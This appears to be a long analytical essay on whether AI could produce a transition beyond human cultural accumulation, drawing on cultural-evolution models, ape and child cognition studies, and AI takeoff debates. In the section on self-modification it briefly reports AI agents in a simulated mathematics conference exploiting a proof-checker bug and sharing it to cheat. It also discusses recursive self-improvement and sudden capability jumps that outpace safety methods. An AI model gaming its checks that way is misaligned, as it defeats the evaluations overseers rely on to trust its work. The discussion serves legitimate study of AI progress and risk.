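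That answer is weaker if the time and effort of learning limit human culture. A copied mind starts with everything its predecessor knew and can spend all its time on new work, which removes the limit set by each person starting again at birth. A mind that moves from machine to machine can also keep learning, so *L*, the experience of one lifetime in Cannell's relation, grows with time instead of staying constant, even if the mind never learns from anyone else. Culture counted as a new scaling relation because it turned a fixed quantity into a growing one, and ending death would also do that.

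A defender of the ceiling view could reasonably reply that civilization outlives its members, so its total knowledge was already growing with time, and copying would only move some of that growth inside individual minds. This argument holds for total knowledge, but it works less well for discoveries that need one mind to know several fields thoroughly, because a person has time to master only one or two.

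### Speech and weight copying

If someone speaks 150 words a minute and each word carries 12 bits of information, as if chosen from about 4,000 equally likely words, they convey 30 bits a second. The true rate may be lower because much of what people say is predictable. At 30 bits a second, a person who listened nonstop for a billion seconds would receive a little under 4 gigabytes.

*FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 gigabytes of weights from the machines that train a model to the machines that run it after every training step. Each update takes 15 to 18 seconds. Sending the weights over the network takes only about 0.7 seconds for each receiving machine, and most of the remaining time is spent gathering, converting and loading them. Even with those delays, the system transfers about 120 billion bits a second, four billion times as many as a person speaking. Reading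 the same data aloud would take about 2,200 years. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports a faster method, which updates models of up to a trillion parameters in 1.3 seconds. Other software can take tens or hundreds of seconds for models that large.

These figures greatly exaggerate the difference in useful knowledge. A single training step changes most weights very little, so most of the 260 gigabytes repeats information the receiving machines already have. A short remark can save a colleague years of work, because the colleague already knows enough to see what follows from it. Weights are also useless to a machine with a different design, whereas people can talk to anyone who shares their language. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that slow communication may have helped people by forcing them to form compact, abstract ideas of the world, and that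 machines that can send everything may never need to do so.

So we can't infer *s* in Cannell's relation, the share of experience that reaches a newcomer, from the speed of a network. But the channel between two machines of the same design will rarely limit *s*.

### Merging minds

Copying the best learner still loses what the others learned, while merging is meant to keep all of it. If 1,000 copies each study something different, with *g* at 0 and σ at 1, the average copy gains 0.58 and the best gains about 7.5. If the copies could combine all their separate gains, the total would be about 577.

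Merging would change the form of Henrich's model by replacing the logarithm of *N* with *N* itself. In Cannell's relation it would only increase *s*, because experience already grows in proportion to the number of people. Whether merging counts as a new kind of intelligence therefore depends on which model one uses, and neither is obviously preferable.

Defenders of the ceiling view reply that people have always combined what they know. A ship combines the work of carpenters, sailmakers and astronomers, none of whom could have built it alone. That's true, but no one person had all of their knowledge, and someone who did might have thought of something that none of them did.

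It's also unclear how much of the 577 anyone could collect. Many copies will have learned the same things, and averaging their weights might yield only the average copy's gain, or even less. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems of the same design can already pool the weight updates they make while learning. They also warn that a system may not be able to learn to make good decisions just from a record of what another system did, and they consider it an open question whether groups of near-identical models can achieve more than the same models working separately.

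### Adding capacity and rewiring

Helm-Burger suggested adding capacity to a mature brain and rewiring it on a large scale, such as by reassigning half of the visual cortex to mathematics. In Henrich's model, either change would lower α or raise β, so both would alter constants.

However, changing a constant can have a large effect. The ratio of α to β appears in an exponent, so lowering it from 7 to 5 cuts the critical population from 616 to 83. A village could then maintain skills that had required a larger society. Some ideas may also be too complex for an ordinary brain to hold. Henrich's model doesn't include such a limit, but if one exists, extra capacity would overcome it, while adding more ordinary learners would not.

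Defenders of the ceiling view think brains are already large enough for the experience they get. The essay *Limits to Learning*, which argues that data is the main limit on intelligence, asks whether you would rather have an IQ of 200 or read the next fifty years of research papers today. Most people would probably take the papers. But the question compares one person's brain with the work of millions of people. It would be fairer to ask what those millions would write if they all had an IQ of 200, and the essay gives no reason to think the difference would be small.

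Rewiring is a weaker candidate for a new transition. It would make a mind better at some things and worse at others, and societies already get much of the benefit by training different people for different jobs. An AI developer can also specialize a model without losing the original abilities, by training one copy as a mathematician and leaving another unchanged.

### Self-modification and trials of altered parts

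Henrich treats α and β as fixed because he assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities. A mind that could redesign itself would use its skill to change α and β, which could alter how growth behaves over time.

In the starting case from the table, skill rises by 0.485 in each generation and reaches 48.5 after a hundred generations. If β instead increases by 0.01 for every point of skill, each gain makes the next one larger, so growth becomes exponential and skill reaches about 8,800 over the same period. The 0.01 is invented, and a smaller value would delay the acceleration, but any positive feedback of this sort eventually makes growth exponential unless something else slows it.

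Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways in which AI systems could improve themselves, and compare each with human history:

- Genetic improvement changes the design, including the code and the chips. Human genes change too slowly for this to have mattered much in recent history, but AI systems could change their designs quickly.
- Memetic improvement adds to the stock of papers, proofs, tools and notes that later systems can use or train on. This is cultural accumulation.
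- Cooperative improvement comes from specialisation, which frees resources for more specialists. As they point out, Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with all the right books.

The best reply for the ceiling view is that culture has long been changing these constants. Writing reduced what each generation lost and scientific training increased what it discovered, so this feedback already existed. Changing the learner's basic design would be new, since people have barely been able to do that. It could make a large difference, but how large depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and evidence on that comes mostly from research productivity.

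The sceptic in the thread also suggested testing altered pieces of a mind while the rest kept working. This can produce larger gains than just raising *N* by treating each altered version as another learner. Suppose a mind's ability is the sum of what its ten parts contribute, and each alteration of a part has an effect drawn from the same distribution as before, with a most common value of 0 and a spread of 1. If the mind tries 1,000 versions of itself, changing all ten parts at random each time, the best version will improve on the original by roughly 20. If it instead uses the 1,000 trials to test 100 versions of each part and keeps the best of each, it improves by about 52.

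Engineers already test parts separately, so a defender of the ceiling view can regard this as an old method applied to minds. The method also works only if the parts are fairly independent, and an improvement to one part of a mind could easily make another part work worse.

Both self-modification and trials depend on being able to tell which version is best. Henrich assumes that learners can always identify the most skilled person. If they choose at random, the result is the same as if the population size *N* were 1, so a large population brings no benefit. Genewein and colleagues call the equivalent difficulty for AI the evaluation problem. Tests have to be general, quick to run and reliable even for abilities that no person has. Genewein and colleagues also describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents found a bug in the proof checker and shared it with one another as a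 way of cheating.

### Experience from mathematics

If the sceptic is right that a mind can make its own material by doing mathematics, Cannell's relation needs a new term:

*E* = *L* + *s* × *N* × *L* + *M*

Here *M* is the experience a mind generates for itself. It grows with available computing power and needs neither other people nor contact with the world. This changes the form of the relation, at least in subjects where a mind can check its own answers.

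A limited mind can learn from mathematics even though every theorem already follows from the axioms, because it doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows. The forty weights in the last section already determined whether any group of them had the right total, but finding out still took a long search.

*Limits to Learning* gives the ceiling view's answer, which is that self-play worked in Go because people made up the rules and a program can follow them exactly. By playing against itself, a program could get practically unlimited experience and surpass centuries of human play in days. Nobody has the complete rules of a living cell or an economy, so finding out how a new drug behaves requires giving it to someone and waiting for the results.

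This is a good argument against expecting *M* to replace experiment, but it still leaves *M* many uses between mathematics and medicine, including in much of engineering and software and in some parts of physics, where people know the relevant laws well enough to simulate them. Another problem, according to evidence that Genewein and colleagues cite, is that models stop improving or get worse if developers simply train them repeatedly on their own output. The results can be better if a model first uses extra computing to improve its answers and then learns from the improved ones. *M* therefore depends on a reliable way to improve answers, which is easiest to find where a proof or a test can show that they are right.

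### From AGI to ASI

Genewein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, discuss several of these changes in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper on how AI might progress beyond the human level. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI) by their standard, a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task, where the experts have ten years and the technology of 2010, and should take perhaps a tenth of the time.

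They list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power. The right-hand column of the table relates each advantage to Henrich's and Cannell's terms, which don't appear in the original list.

| Advantage | Example | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Reading several books in seconds | Cuts the cost of learning what others know |
| Faster internal processing | Thinking more quickly, or along many lines at once | Fits more rounds of learning into a year |
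| Larger working memory and better memorisation | Memorising large parts of the internet | Lowers α and may raise the limit on what one mind can hold |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a better computer, perhaps while running | Lengthens *L* and allows extra capacity |
| Lossless replication | Copying a mind with all its memories, or pausing and restoring it | Removes copying losses and lets *N* grow quickly |
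| Sharing experience at high bandwidth | Replaying what another system saw, or pooling its learning | Raises *s* and may allow gains to add up |

Genewein and colleagues then describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence, which could run in parallel. Developers could continue to scale up computing, models and data, although it's uncertain how much each increase would improve ability. They could find a fundamentally different method, which is almost impossible to forecast. Many AI systems could form a group that acts as a single agent, such as a fully automated company, but researchers understand such groups poorly. Finally, AI systems could improve AI, and this process might accelerate dramatically or soon stall.

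Two of these pathways are consistent with the ceiling view. Genewein and colleagues argue that millions of AI systems, each at about the human level but much faster, could exceed any human organisation even if none of them were a genius. That would change the world enormously, but it would still be cultural accumulation with larger inputs. A different method, or AI systems that keep redesigning themselves, would be more likely to produce something the ceiling view rules out.

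They also list seven things that could slow or stop progress, with possible remedies:

- Developers may run out of good training data. Simulations and AI-generated material could supply more.
- The demand for money, chips and energy may grow too fast to sustain. Income from AI and more efficient methods would help.
- Large neural networks trained in roughly the present way may never reach AGI. Researchers could extend the method or replace it, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems.
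- Research may get harder as people use up the easier ideas. Large numbers of artificial researchers could make up for this.
- AI systems may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts, because they learn mainly from human ones. Learning directly from the world might overcome this.
- Developers may lack good enough tests to guide further improvement. AI could help to write and run them.
- Governments or the public may slow AI down deliberately, especially after accidents. Competition between countries would push the other way.

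Genewein and colleagues regard the importance of each as an open question. The fifth, which they call the abstraction barrier, bears most directly on the ceiling view. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but no one person in 1600 could have done it either. People needed three centuries, new instruments and one another's results, so a fairer comparison would give a large group of models laboratories and time. If the barrier is real, individual AI systems might stall near the human level while large groups of them went far beyond it, which is close to what Cannell expected.

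## Apes, early humans and laboratory studies of culture

Cannell claims that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain and that people owe their lead over apes to culture. Researchers can check both claims against other species, and the evidence for them is fairly good, though less tidy than he suggests. Drawing a conclusion about AI from these claims is harder.

### The human brain as a large primate brain

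Cows and chimpanzees both have brains of about 400 grams, yet they differ greatly in what they can do. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), argues that brains of similar weight can hold very different numbers of neurons, or nerve cells. Her laboratory breaks brain tissue down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts them. Among rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons are also bigger. Among primates, it is only ten or eleven times as large, so a big primate brain holds far more neurons than a rodent brain of the same weight would.

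People have about 86 billion neurons, the number expected for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms. A rodent brain of that weight would have about 12 billion. Herculano-Houzel estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas, and suggests that humans may be cleverer than other apes simply because they have about three times as many neurons.

Gorillas weigh at least as much as people but have much smaller brains. Suzana Herculano-Houzel attributes this to the difficulty of getting enough food. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain uses 516, a quarter of what the whole body needs. Going from an orangutan-sized brain to a human one would have required about 360 more kilocalories a day, which apes could hardly get from a raw diet. She thinks our ancestors managed it by cooking.

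In 2013 Herculano-Houzel also predicted that humans had more neurons than any other animal, but in *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human figure. Of these, 251 billion were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, leaving about 6 billion elsewhere. The human cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and planning, has around 17 billion. Perhaps intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. The long-finned pilot whale is an exception, though, as Mortensen and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex*, estimated that it has about 37 billion cortical neurons. Whales may be more intelligent than we realise, or neurons may be of little use for developing technology without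 hands and fire.

A count of neurons also leaves out how they connect, and two brains with the same number of cells in every region could still process information quite differently. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*, the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and self-control, takes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Those percentages measure size and date back to the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in the early twentieth century. Gabi and colleagues counted cells instead and found no relative expansion in the number of prefrontal neurons, as Neuroscience News reported in *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark of the Human Brain* (2016). The anthropologist Ralph Holloway instead held, in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, that reorganisation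 of the brain had mattered at least as much as growth.

The cell counts haven't shown the kind of design difference from other primates that Hanson said could change his view of intelligence, which supports the ceiling view. But they can also support the opposite conclusion. If evolution produced human brains by adding more of what ape brains already had, then the additions were evidently useful, and the supply of calories limited them. A data centre has no such limit, or at least a much higher one.

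### Apes and small children on the same tests

The best-known comparison of human and ape minds, *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007), tested whether people are better than apes at thinking in general or mainly at learning from others. The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but were years away from school. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as cups changed places or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were social, such as copying a solution, using a pointing gesture to find food, or working out what somebody was trying to do, which psychologists call theory of mind.

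The average percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tests | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| All social tests | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Herrmann and colleagues argued that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount on both halves, but they led only on the social half. So children seem to start with a special talent for learning from other people and to use it to gain the rest of their abilities.

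The tie on causes and tools, however, depends on a single trial, raking in a reward with a stick, in which chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. On the other three causal tasks, such as working out from a rattle which cup held the food, children averaged about 80% and chimpanzees about 63%. Much of the social gap comes from the three trials on copying. Without them, it falls from 38 points to about 20, not much more than the 17-point gap on those three causal tasks. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged that the distinctively human ability might be understanding hidden causes of any kind, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to general intelligence than to a talent for culture.

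Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) argue in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that comparing the apes with the children is unsound. The children had grown up in families where people often point at things, while the apes lived in sanctuaries. The apes were 3 to 21 years old, and none was the same age as any of the children. Researchers also recruited the two groups in different ways and tested them in different surroundings. In an earlier study of pointing, children did better than apes on average, but two apes raised in people's homes did about as well as the children.

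Two apes are a small sample. Unfamiliar surroundings should also have lowered the chimpanzees' scores on the physical tasks, but they matched the children there, and the apes were bolder than the children with new people and objects. However, growing up with human gestures would help mainly on social tasks, where the difference appeared. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones. Dogs haven't built up a culture, so doing well on social tests like these can't be enough to start one.

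Using the study to support Cannell's claim that humans without culture are not much smarter than apes has another problem, which is that a toddler's brain is still growing. A fair test would compare adult apes with adult humans who had grown up without any culture. Nobody could ethically run that test, and the children who have grown up in extreme isolation also suffered neglect that would have harmed any mind.

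### The cultural niche and the cognitive niche

Humans live in nearly every habitat on land, and most of them got there without much genetic change. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), attributes this to people's ability to reason. Plants and animals are slow to evolve new defences such as poison, shells and speed, but people can work out a trap or a way of removing the poison within a lifetime. Language lets them share what they find, so reasoning and language make each other more valuable. A post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010), adds that longer childhoods would have evolved alongside these abilities, because children needed time to learn.

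Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that nobody is clever enough to work out how to live in a place like the Arctic by reasoning alone. Their example is being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Survival there requires caribou skins from the autumn hunt, waterproof double stitching, snow houses with a sunken entrance, lamps that burn seal fat, and harpoons with detachable heads. The island has no trees, so the Inuit made bows from short pieces of driftwood or antler backed with woven sinew.

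Sir John Franklin's expedition got stuck in the ice near King William Island in 1846, with well-equipped ships and a large library. The men had about two years to work out how to live off the island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries, and all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make clothes, hunt seals and drive dogs, and survived.

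Boyd and colleagues also describe the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make the group's equipment, and the survivors lost the kayak, the bow and the fishing spear. They remembered that these had existed but couldn't make them, even though fish were plentiful and the group was shrinking. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island showed them how, and they took up all three at once.

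These cases make it hard to believe that raw intelligence explains how people live in the Arctic. But Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain, so comparing them varies culture while holding intelligence constant. The comparison can show that culture matters a great deal, but not whether more intelligence would also have mattered. A chimpanzee couldn't have learned to sew a parka from the Netsilik, and a mind as far beyond Franklin's officers as they were beyond chimpanzees might have quickly worked out how to make the sinew-backed bow. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning. They deny only that this is enough to explain human success.

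Pinker and his critics both think that reasoning and social learning evolved together, so their disagreement is more about the relative importance of the two than it first appears. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* (Richerson and Boyd, 2020) describes our ape ancestor as already highly intelligent and moderately dependent on culture for its tools. If so, human culture developed in an unusually intelligent animal, and nobody has shown that a less intelligent one could have made use of it.

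### Experiments on accumulation

Psychologists have tried to watch skills build up from one learner to the next, which fossils and shipwrecks can't show. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave groups of animals and children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which required the one before. Sliding a door gave a small reward, pressing a button gave a better one, and turning a dial gave the best.

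After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four others had reached the second. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children, who were three or four years old, had only two and a half hours, but in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. They told one another what to do, copied one another and gave away some of their stickers. Those who received more of this help got further. The chimpanzees did almost none of this and mostly acted for their own benefit.

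This supports the idea that social learning is what apes lack. But the children also had language, which may make it easier to think through a sequence of steps as well as to explain one. Helping and understanding went together in the experiment, so separating them would take a different design.

In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers instead of the species. Students recreated a complicated picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then left instructions for the next group. Some could learn from one predecessor and others from five. After ten generations, students with five teachers had become much better at the task, while those with one had not improved. In a second experiment, the first generation were experts at tying knots, and the skill decayed faster when each learner had only one teacher. By the end of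 both experiments, every participant with five teachers outperformed every participant with one.

Henrich's formula predicts something like this, because the best of five teachers will usually be better than one picked at random. But the students also combined techniques from several people instead of only copying the best, which the formula leaves out. Ability was about the same in both conditions, so the whole difference came from the connections between people. For AI, this is evidence that the ceiling view's mechanism, connecting ordinary minds better, can produce large gains without improving any of those minds.

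Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*, participants had five tries at making a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. Each participant then passed their last two arrangements, with the speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding did not improve. Later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two unfamiliar wheels would be quicker.

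When participants could also pass on a written theory, their successors didn't build faster wheels. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the axle and where the centre of mass is when the wheel starts to roll. The theories were usually incomplete, and someone who inherited a theory about one of these factors tended to stop exploring the other.

The wheel experiment shows that a group can know more, in a practical sense, than any of its members. It is less clear how far this result extends. Four weights on four spokes have a limited number of positions, and people could find good ones by trial and error. Most random changes to a jet engine or a vaccine make it worse, and each test is expensive. An engineer who knew both principles could also have set the wheel up nearly perfectly on the first try, while the chain needed several people to come close, so the experiment doesn't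 show that understanding has little value.

### Bumblebees and chimpanzees

Two experiments from 2024 make it harder to defend Boyd and colleagues' 2011 claim that there were no convincing cases of animals building up, through social learning, complex behaviour that they could not learn individually.

*Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone* (Bridges et al., 2024) describes an experiment with a small box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before pushing a red one to reach sugar water. Untrained colonies given up to 24 days failed to open it. The researchers taught a few bees by rewarding the first step until they had learned the second, then paired each trained bee with a naive one. Five of the fifteen naive bees learned the whole sequence without ever being rewarded for the first step.

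Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a peanut dispenser. To use it, a chimpanzee had to pick up a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, drop the ball in and close the drawer. None of them worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

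In both cases people invented the solution and taught it to the first animal. The animals showed that they could learn things they could not have discovered themselves, but not that they produce and accumulate such knowledge in the wild. That still weakens Cannell's contrast between creatures that share what they learn and creatures that don't, since apparently even an insect with a brain smaller than a sesame seed can learn a little of what another has discovered.

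In *Human Culture Is Uniquely Open-Ended Rather than Uniquely Cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude that accumulation and accurate copying both occur in other species, and that human culture is instead distinguished by the unlimited range of things it can come to include. This fits the definition of the cultural transition as the start of accumulation without an evident limit. If bees and apes can pass on discoveries, something else must have made human culture open-ended, and a general ability to combine ideas is one obvious candidate.

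### Does a larger population accumulate more?

Both Cannell's scaling relation and Henrich's model give population an important role, but the historical evidence for it is mixed. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania*, compared fishing tools in ten island societies at about the time of first European contact. Hawaii had some 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. But the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people, had 19 kinds, fewer than the 22 on Tikopia, which had 1,500 people. Overall, larger populations clearly tended to have more kinds of tool, though the sample is small and Hawaii has a big influence on the trend.

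Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) argued against this approach in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*. The models assume that learners can find and copy the best person available, but in many small societies children learn mostly from their parents, so a larger population would not help much. Studies of hunter-gatherers have also tended to find that toolkits depend more on environmental risk than on population size, and early humans were all hunter-gatherers. There are also no good estimates of Stone Age population sizes, so it is easy to match any burst of invention with a supposed rise in population.

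Defenders of the population theory have replied that the relevant number is how many people exchange ideas, not the total population. This correction is sensible and agrees with the experiment on numbers of teachers. In *Population Connectivity Shapes the Distribution and Complexity of Chimpanzee Cumulative Culture*, Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) found that the chimpanzee groups with the most complex sets of tools tended to have genetic links with one another, presumably because migrating females had carried skills between them. But the theory is harder to refute if its supporters can choose the relevant population after seeing the data. For AI, the dispute means that *N* in Cannell's relation may be a poor guide, because a trillion minds that learn only from a few neighbours could accumulate knowledge more slowly than a million that learn from everyone.

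### Yudkowsky's reading of the fossils

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew the most optimistic conclusion about the value of better brains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that if each improvement to a brain were much harder to find than the last, or achieved much less, human evolution should have slowed sharply as our ancestors became more intelligent, and he saw no sign that it had. The same slow process of mutation and selection that produced apes went on to produce humans, whose brains are only a few times larger, in a short time by evolutionary standards. He therefore expected an AI that could work on its own design to find worthwhile improvements without much difficulty too.

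Herculano-Houzel infers neuron counts for extinct species from the size of their skulls, and her estimates are roughly what he would expect. They rise from 27–35 billion neurons in *Australopithecus* and its relatives to 50–60 billion in early members of our genus, 62 billion in *Homo erectus*, and 76–90 billion in Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*, with no apparent sign of nearing a limit.

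But the series measures neuron numbers, not cognitive ability. *Homo erectus* had about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that it left few signs of elaborate cultural differences between groups. Neuron numbers reached the modern range hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed. Nearly everything that makes humans seem so far ahead of apes happened after brains had stopped growing, as the ceiling view predicts. Culture also makes the evidence for rising returns harder to interpret. Once there is something worth learning, better learners gain more from it, so selection for larger brains could have continued even if each extra neuron added less and less to what an individual could work out alone.

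### Christiano's argument and Ngo's doubts

Paul Christiano thinks the jump from apes to humans reveals more about evolution than about intelligence. Chimpanzees depend very little on technology or passing on knowledge, so evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities these require, and some simple changes that would have greatly improved them probably went unused. Evolution doesn't favor a trait because it will help an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from a shared culture than the group does. When conditions changed and these abilities became more useful, they could improve very quickly.

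AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. If a simple change would make a system much more useful, someone has probably already found it, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly, though still very fast.

Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls this a plausible consideration but "far from fully convincing". He asks why other animals never developed much culture, and divides his confidence between three possible explanations:

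- Culture isn't very useful until a species has enough general and social ability (40%).
- Culture would have been useful, but evolution wasn't selecting for it (45%).
- Advanced cultural skills are too complex for less capable animals to acquire (15%).

Only the explanation about selection fits Christiano's argument. The other two make culture depend on individual ability, so even a designer who wanted culture from the start might have seen none for a long time and then a jump.

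Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect such a jump. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes, on average, with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. In general, the average is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. A species whose copying steadily improves will therefore benefit little for a long time and then a great deal. Ngo cites work by Lewis and Laland that found this pattern. The pattern doesn't include a further jump, because once skills are almost never lost, copying them better can't add much.

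Ngo also doubts that developers would spot every simple improvement. He thinks someone who studied chimpanzees but had never seen a culture would probably not have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from one. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after an influential book criticised an early version. Developers also don't design most of what a modern system does. They set up a training process, which may miss a valuable ability that it doesn't reward, as evolution did. Ngo thought there was only a 30% chance that people would continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

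One reader objected that what developers aim for matters more than how skilled they are. The reader argued that even clumsy developers would notice culture-like abilities early if they kept measuring usefulness and those abilities were useful. Ngo answered with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilization. Christiano would expect the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be just as abrupt.

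Christiano's argument would make a second cultural transition less sudden but no less likely, since gradual change can also produce something new.

### Pope, Kulveit and the unused supply of learning

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope goes further than Christiano and argues that AI forecasters should ignore the human example. A "sharp left turn" is AI safety slang for a sudden jump in ability across many fields that safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope thinks humans went through one because, until then, evolution had preserved almost nothing of what animals learned.

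He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which makes about 1.2 billion updates over a 20-year generation. Evolution updates the genes once in that time, and what an animal learns is lost when it dies. If culture saves just one part in 10,000 of what each person learns, that still amounts to about 100,000 updates for each genetic one. Progress could therefore accelerate without a sudden improvement in the brain, once culture preserved some of what people learned.

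Human culture had a neglected supply of learning a billion times larger than the evolutionary process shaping the species, but Pope sees no comparable waste in AI. Developers put most of their computing into one large training run rather than training a billion small models for a lifetime each and then deleting them. They usually start the next model from scratch, but each run uses so much more computing than the last that reusing the earlier work would save little of it. If each model takes ten times as much computing as its predecessor, all the earlier models combined took only about 11% as much as the newest one.

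Pope leaves open the possibility that AI could take off quickly. AI systems might speed up AI research, or collect new data much faster than people can. He expects either to cause a smaller relative jump than culture did. He also thinks that human abilities became general because people kept widening what they learned from, so he sees no reason to expect an AI to become more general without wider training data.

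The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied that nobody understands the human case well enough to say that its cause is absent from AI. Animals had ways of passing on what they learned long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents, and in two regions of a monkey's brain about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do it. Kulveit asks why, if preserving what others had learned was so clearly useful and animals could already do some of it, they didn't evolve to do much more. He suspects that something else changed first and made learning from others more worthwhile.

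To show how different the cause could have been, he imagines that our ancestors could already copy one another well, but that a certain string of 128 bits worked as a magic spell and gave anyone who repeated it a large advantage. Everything would change suddenly once somebody stumbled on the string. The first really useful symbols or habits of cooperation may have had a similar effect. Once ideas began to spread faster than they died out, they could evolve in their own right and lead to trade, specialised work and the use of fire.

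Imitating a parent conveys much less than speech and rarely conveys why something works, so Pope's account may still hold in a weaker form. But the 2024 studies of bumblebees and chimpanzees support Kulveit on the main factual point, that animals passed on some of what they learned, so it was not all lost when they died.

Kulveit also warns against inferring the origins of culture from the traits of modern humans. People have been adapting to culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, so a trait that now sets them apart may be a result of culture rather than its cause. Chihuahuas differ from wolves in many ways, but those differences don't explain why wolves first came to live with people. Similarly, the talent for learning from others that toddlers showed in Herrmann's tests could have evolved after culture had become important, in which case it doesn't explain how our ancestors crossed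 the threshold.

Finally, Kulveit thinks Pope overlooks how much AI systems learn and then lose. Someone could explain a new idea to GPT-4, the leading model in 2023 when both were writing, and it would know nothing about the idea in the next conversation. This resembles an animal that learns throughout its life and passes nothing on. How much such learning is worth depends on what AI systems learn in use that people don't already know. So does whether saving it would count as a new transition or as culture extending to machines.

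### What one transition can show about another

The human case shows that a large, broad gain in ability was possible from a starting point that gave little sign of it. A close observer of apes five million years ago would have had no good reason to predict spaceflight. The absence of visible candidates is therefore a poor reason to think another transition unlikely, but the human case doesn't make one likely either, because many things have happened only once.

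The number of transitions depends on what we count. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight changes in how living things store and pass on information, including the genetic code, sex, many-celled bodies and, most recently, language. Cannell's critics count this broadly, and on their count a ninth transition would not be surprising. Cannell counts only changes that let individuals save what they learn, which leaves one. Biological evidence doesn't settle which count is right.

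Finding the cause would help more than counting, but it also has limits. If Pope is right that culture worked by removing a bottleneck that AI doesn't have, neither Yudkowsky nor a defender of the ceiling view could cite the human jump as a precedent, because removing one bottleneck doesn't show whether others remain. For example, limited working memory might be holding a mind back in ways that nobody would notice until someone built a mind with more.

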